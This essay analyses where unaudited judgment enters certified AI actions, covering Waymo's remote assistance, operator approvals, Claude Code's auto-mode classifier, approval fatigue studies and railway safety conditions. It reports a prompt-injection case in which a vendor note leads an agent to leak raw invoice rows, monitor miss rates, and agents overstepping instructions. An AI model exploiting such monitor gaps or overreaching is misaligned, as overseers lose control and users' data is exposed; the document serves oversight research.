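Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that about 70 people at a time were available to help its vehicles worldwide (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). Its fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026), or roughly 36 per person. That could easily be enough people on a normal day. If each request takes one minute and each vehicle makes one request an hour, the 70 people would receive about 2,500 requests an hour and could handle 4,200.

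Suppose that 500 vehicles drive into a power cut and start asking every six minutes. Those vehicles make 5,000 requests an hour and the other 2,000 vehicles still make 2,000, or 7,000 in total. The backlog grows by 2,800 requests an hour, and after one hour a new request waits 40 minutes. The company would need 117 people to keep up, although 42 are enough on a normal day. Only the 70 people and the approximate size of the fleet come from the reports. An operator must therefore pay for enough capacity for the busiest hour or accept delays when many checks arrive together.

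The power cut may also have made it harder to answer the requests. CBS News reports that the vehicles lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Most pulled over and parked, but there were 63 reported cases of vehicles stopped in intersections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also says the outage knocked out mobile networks. These accounts don't show how much of the disruption came from the backlog and how much from the lost connection. Hiring more people would have helped only with the backlog.

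Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so remote assistants might have had to move particular vehicles first. The cost model above treats each output separately, so it doesn't account for how one unanswered request can delay vehicles that have already received their answers.

Waymo's remedy was to send its vehicles information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This could replace many separate confirmations with one shared fact, reducing requests when people are busiest. But wrong or late information could mislead every vehicle in the area at once.

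## Does checking the conditions bring back unaudited judgment?

When a Waymo car requests confirmation of its choice at a dark traffic signal, the remote assistant's answer helps decide whether the car crosses. Similarly, if someone has to judge whether a condition for a certified action holds, the action also depends on that judgment, even if experts spent a year auditing the world model.

We can set out the worry as an argument with four premises:

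1. A certificate covers an action only if certain facts about the situation hold.
2. Some of these facts require interpretation, because no instrument or record settles them.
3. Under strict checking, whoever interprets them can decide whether the action runs.
4. Auditors may have examined that person or program much less closely than the world model.

If all four are true, some certified actions depend on judgment that nobody has properly audited.

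The third premise is true but weaker than it sounds. The interpreter can block any action, but can't approve one that fails for another reason. In the travel contract, an interpreter who overrates a hotel still can't get a 2,500-euro booking approved, because no proof can show that it fits the 2,000-euro budget. The interpreter's power depends on how much the condition leaves to judgment. If the condition is "the hotel's rating is at least 7", the proof still has to cover the budget and the passport, but if it is "this booking is acceptable", the interpreter decides almost everything.

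The fourth premise is a factual claim, and it has to be judged case by case.

### Where the judgment goes

#### A perception network

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a machine-learning system, has no guarantee. The car uses the median of the three readings.

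Suppose a lorry is 20 m ahead in clear weather. The radar reads 20.2 m, the laser 19.9 m and the camera, wrongly, 45 m. The median is 20.2 m, so the camera's mistake has no effect. Now suppose the vehicle is instead a motorcycle too narrow for the radar's guarantee, and the radar reads 60 m. The median is then 45 m, so the car may brake too late. That distance comes from the camera, the only sensor without a guarantee.

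Vin and colleagues prove that the distance is accurate when both guarantees apply, and test the system in simulation under the remaining conditions. This division is sensible, but to make a moving car rely on the proof only where it applies, an engineer would need a way to recognise narrow vehicles and rain, which might well be another perception network.

#### An operator's confirmation

A condition may also be that the user approves. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A malicious note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

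The user has approved this recipient, and nothing about the request looks wrong. If the user clicks "approve", the condition "the user approved this transfer" is true, and a proof that relies on it is correct. But the user never approved sending the raw rows, and may not know that the file contains them.

#### A service provider's promise

A hotel promises to hold a room, and the contract's records list the room as "held". Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the parties have to agree on what such an entry means. It could mean that the hotel issued a confirmation or that the room is still available to the family.

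With the second meaning, the hotel does some of the interpreting. If it is overbooked and offers a room in another building, its staff may think they have kept the promise. The world model's auditors probably never looked at how the hotel handles overbooking.

#### An AI expert

Some clauses need a judgment that the parties can't readily express as a formula, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these clauses, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert", which can be a language model with a fixed prompt, a vision model or a human reviewer. The contract treats the expert's verdict as true.

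In the travel contract, the expert is a language model that rates hotels from photos and reviews. A hotel with damp rooms and flattering photos might get an 8, which is enough for a booking. The record would still be accurate, because it contains only the expert's answer, and the proof for the booking would be correct. If the parties also defined safety in terms of the recorded rating, every assumption of the safety theorem would still hold.

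Ciliberto and colleagues warn that someone could write a hotel description to get a favourable verdict. They suggest testing proposed experts on borderline and adversarial examples, fixing what evidence the expert receives, and limiting repeated attempts to get a better answer. They also say that checking proofs can't establish whether the expert captures the judgment the parties wanted.

### The case for narrow questions

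One reply is that somebody has to exercise judgment with or without certificates, and that certificates divide that judgment into smaller questions. A reviewer may only have to find out whether a hotel charges a fee at the desk, rather than decide whether the whole booking is safe.

Mistakes in narrow answers are also easier to discover. The hotel will eventually send a bill, so anyone can check the answer about the fee against it. There is often no similar check for the question "was this action safe?", since an unsafe action can turn out well by luck.

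*SEAM* (2026) offers some evidence that AI models handle narrow questions better than broad ones. It tested computer-use agents on web tasks in which a recorded fact about a person made it harmful to confirm a request. When shown the same pages and asked what the record contained, the models answered correctly in 84 to 95% of tasks. When asked whether to proceed or stop, they answered "stop" in only 29 to 45% of the harmful tasks if the fact was in the site record they were viewing, and in 2 to 14% if they had read it in an email several screens earlier.

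So the models often had the fact but did not draw the conclusion. A certificate can divide the work so that the model reports the fact and a proof combines it with the rule. This helps only if someone has written a rule that makes the fact relevant, because otherwise no one will ask the model about it.

Hossain and colleagues ran a similar comparison with people. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions:

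| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

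In the invoice example, the last interface would show that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the rules. The reviewer would then only have to compare one consequence with one instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the final step, from the log to the stated consequence, is less certain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The analysis was exploratory. Even with the best interface, about a quarter of the unsafe requests got through.

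The consequence statement also has to come from somewhere. In the study it was always correct. In a separate test, the monitor that would produce it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If reviewers approved every violation that the monitor missed and 24.2% of the others, about 32% would go through, much the same as with the plain log. (This is a pessimistic estimate, since a reviewer could still notice some of the missed violations in the history.)

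### Four tests for an answer

A narrow question isn't enough by itself. An answer is easier to audit than an open judgment of safety if it also passes four tests:

- **The question is explicit.** Two people with the same facts should give the same answer. "Will the hotel charge more than 900 euros in total?" passes, but "is the price reasonable?" doesn't.
- **Someone has measured the error rate.** The measurement should use conditions similar to those in which the system will operate.
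- **The answerer is independent of the AI that proposes the action.** The AI shouldn't be able to choose the answerer or control the evidence, and the two shouldn't make the same mistakes.
- **The system logs the answer, and people can challenge it.** The log should include the evidence, because a bare "yes" gives a challenger nothing to examine.

Here is how the first three tests might apply to the four places above:

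| Who answers | A question that is explicit enough | A way to measure errors | A threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception network | Is the gap more than 20.375 m? | Compare readings with surveyed distances | The driving system uses the same camera |
| Operator | Does this file contain raw invoice rows? | Plant requests with known answers | The agent describes the file |
| Service provider | Will the total charge be at most 900 euros? | Compare promises with bills | The provider earns money from a "yes" |
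| AI expert | Do the photos show a lift? | Have people recheck a sample | The hotel chooses the photos |

A right to challenge is most useful before an irreversible action, such as sending a passport. For expert verdicts, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a contract can keep the verdict binding but specify when new evidence allows a review, which leaves the family a way to correct a mistake.

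A system in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passes some of these tests. It uses no formal certificates, but it replaces a human approver with a program. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the program, a language model classifier that allows or blocks the agent's riskier actions before they run.

Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The 52 cases are the most realistic test of dangerous actions, but there are so few that the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

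The classifier is also partly independent of the agent. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. However, both are Claude models, so they may share weaknesses.

The classifier does worst on the first test. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes, which doesn't obviously include permission to overwrite the project's history. Deciding whether a vague request covers a particular action still takes open-ended judgment, even when the only possible answers are "allow" and "block".

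### What approval rates show

There is more data on operators' answers than on anyone else's, because coding agents ask for permission so often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The earlier post reported 93%.

An approval rate doesn't measure how carefully people check. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and two reviewers each approve 97%. The careful reviewer might reject all 100 dangerous requests, along with 200 harmless ones that aren't useful. The careless reviewer might reject 300 at random and catch about 3 of the dangerous ones.

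Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. It also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This is consistent with reflexive approval of single commands, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

A planted request gives better evidence, because the right answer is known. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share who blocked it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

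The company ran this study itself, on a feature it was about to make the default. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. The result probably overstates how careless ordinary users are, but manual approval would look reliable only if the overstatement were very large.

The figures also show how little a second approver may add. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would still have let 110 through. If their errors had been independent, about 100 would have gone through. The testers therefore did slightly worse on the commands that the classifier missed, the ones where a second opinion matters, than on the other dangerous commands.

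#### Deciding in advance

If people tire of approving each action, they could set rules at the start, much as an operator settles a condition at installation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group reviewed each action themselves, and another let a model review them. A third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

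The people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that ran in this group.

Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, so participants may have been happy to have some of the extras they approved. But the study shows that people won't necessarily settle conditions in advance when given the chance.

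There is also a judgment in deciding which rule applies. Yan built a tool in which a language model sorts other tools into categories, such as those that delete or spend. On 100 tools it had not seen before, it agreed with human labels on the main action for 90%. If the model doesn't recognise that a tool spends money, a user's rule against spending may never come into play. (The experiment used labels that researchers had checked, so these errors did not affect its results.)

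#### Why people approve

Several studies suggest that people approve AI actions for reasons other than agreeing with them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let actions through without review, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. An example of an uninformative prompt is a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains. Because the study only examined reports of problems, it can't be used to estimate how often approval fails.

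*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A program that learned a standing rule from someone's past approvals could therefore learn to allow actions that the person approved only because they were tired.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that people overseeing agents readily noticed visible failures but often missed silent defects while remaining confident. This is a problem for checking side conditions, because a false one often looks just like a true one. For example, an outdated hotel price looks the same on the screen as a current one.

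### Railways and cars

In some industries, component makers have long given users conditions to meet. In railway signalling, a supplier may sell the same electronic equipment to many railways. The equipment's safety case, a structured argument that it is safe, comes with safety-related application conditions, which a railway must meet for the argument to apply. One condition might require staff to test a part every 12 months.

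CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the European standard for such equipment, covers both generic products and systems for specific applications. Under its 2003 edition, whoever built the larger system had to show that it met each condition from a supplier's safety case, or pass the condition on to the next user. A condition could therefore pass through several companies before it reached a signaller or a maintenance worker. CENELEC's guide *SIST-TP CLC/TR 50506-2* (2010) included a scheme for classifying these conditions and another for managing them.

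Railway engineers have found with this practice that a long list of conditions is difficult to manage and that strict conditions can make a product hard to use. Ambiguous wording is more dangerous, because the user may not take the precaution the supplier intended. For example, if the condition is "Keep the equipment room adequately ventilated", the railway has to decide what is adequate. It could check "keep the room below 40 °C" by measuring the temperature.

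Carmakers have a similar arrangement under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A chip maker may not know which car will contain its chip, so it designs for an assumed use and lists its assumptions of use in a manual. It might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it stops responding. The carmaker then has to check that the vehicle has such a circuit, and if it doesn't, someone has to change the design. The sensor makers' guarantees in *ScenicProver* are conditional in the same way, because they depend on the width of the vehicle ahead or on clear air.

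Both practices do better on the first test than an approval prompt does, at least when the wording is good, because they turn hidden assumptions into a list. The engineers who reused software for Ariane 5 had no such list, since the unit's specification left out the restrictions on its use. But few public figures seem to exist on how many conditions a typical railway or car project receives, or how often users overlook them, so we can't say how reliably the people at the end of the chain meet them.

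The two cases also differ in scale, since a railway can spend months settling the conditions for one installation, while a software agent may need answers to several questions for every action.

### Keeping the judgment visible

#### A tree of responsibilities

The tree of conditions in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* also shows where people have to rely on judgment, because the parties mark each condition as proved, promised by a named party, mitigated or accepted as a risk. A condition can have more than one mark. For example, a hotel might promise to honour a reservation while a monitor checks whether it does.

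The marks have to be read together. Fidelity, the assumption that the records stay true, can be marked as proved because it follows mathematically from the conditions below it. But one of those conditions may be the payment provider's promise to reject instructions from anyone without the proper authority. Someone who read only the top of the tree could think the proof of fidelity didn't depend on such a promise.

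Before signing, the parties can record who answers for each remaining condition, what evidence there is that it holds, and what happens if it fails. For example, if the provider's statements don't match the payment instructions, the contract could automatically refund the family from money set aside. Ciliberto and colleagues stress that agreeing to answer for a failure doesn't replace evidence that the service stays within its limits.

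#### Approval receipts and a review budget

In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang (2026) proposes a record for each action, called an action certificate, though it is not a mathematical proof that the action is safe. It includes what the system assumed when it made the decision and a receipt for any approval, with the approver's identity and the time. It also states whether the approval could have stopped the action or whether the evidence only arrived afterwards. This distinction is useful because the two cases can look alike in an ordinary log.

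The design also aims to minimise the expected harm from dangerous actions that escape review, while keeping the expected human attention spent on reviews within a budget. In Wang's test, 29.2% of 96 recorded cases went to explicit review. At that rate, 100,000 actions would need 29,200 reviews, or about 269 hours of work at the 33.2 seconds per review that Hossain and colleagues measured for their best interface. With a budget of 100 hours, a person could review only about 11% of the actions. The share sent to review in real use could be very different, because Wang chose the mix of cases.

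Wang's system sent every case to the intended outcome, such as approval or a block. This is weak evidence about real use, since the 96 cases came from only 24 templates and the scenarios are not public. Wang got a more informative result by removing the part that protects the integrity of the records. The share of cases with a complete record fell from 100% to 70.8%, but the decisions were as accurate as before. Good decisions can therefore have incomplete records, and there is no reason why bad decisions couldn't have complete ones.

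#### Proofs, tests and assumptions

Vin and colleagues' tool produces a tree of claims in which a reader can trace the overall result to the proofs, tests and assumptions behind it. It also combines probabilities using the union bound. Suppose the brakes work as required with probability at least 99%, and the distance reading is accurate with probability at least 95%. Then both are true with probability at least

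0.99 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.94

The tool lets a user enter a probability as an assumption, then calculates with it as if it came from a sound test. In the braking example, Vin and colleagues assume the 99% figure for the brakes, reasoning that outside testing could establish it. A user who entered 99.9% instead would raise the result from 94% to 94.9% without any new evidence. The record at least labels the number as an assumption, so a reader can ask where it came from.

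#### Rechecking the answers

All three kinds of record help identify who or what made a judgment, but they don't show that the judgment was right. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the danger of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. It argues that developers should collect evidence about risks throughout a system's life, instead of assembling an argument when the system is ready for release.

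For individual answers, a log makes this possible if someone rechecks a sample. If an operator rechecks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no mistakes, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The log then provides the measurement that the second test requires. But this works only for questions that someone can still answer later. For example, the operator can still check the hotel's bill next month, but not whether the pedestrian was about to step into the road.
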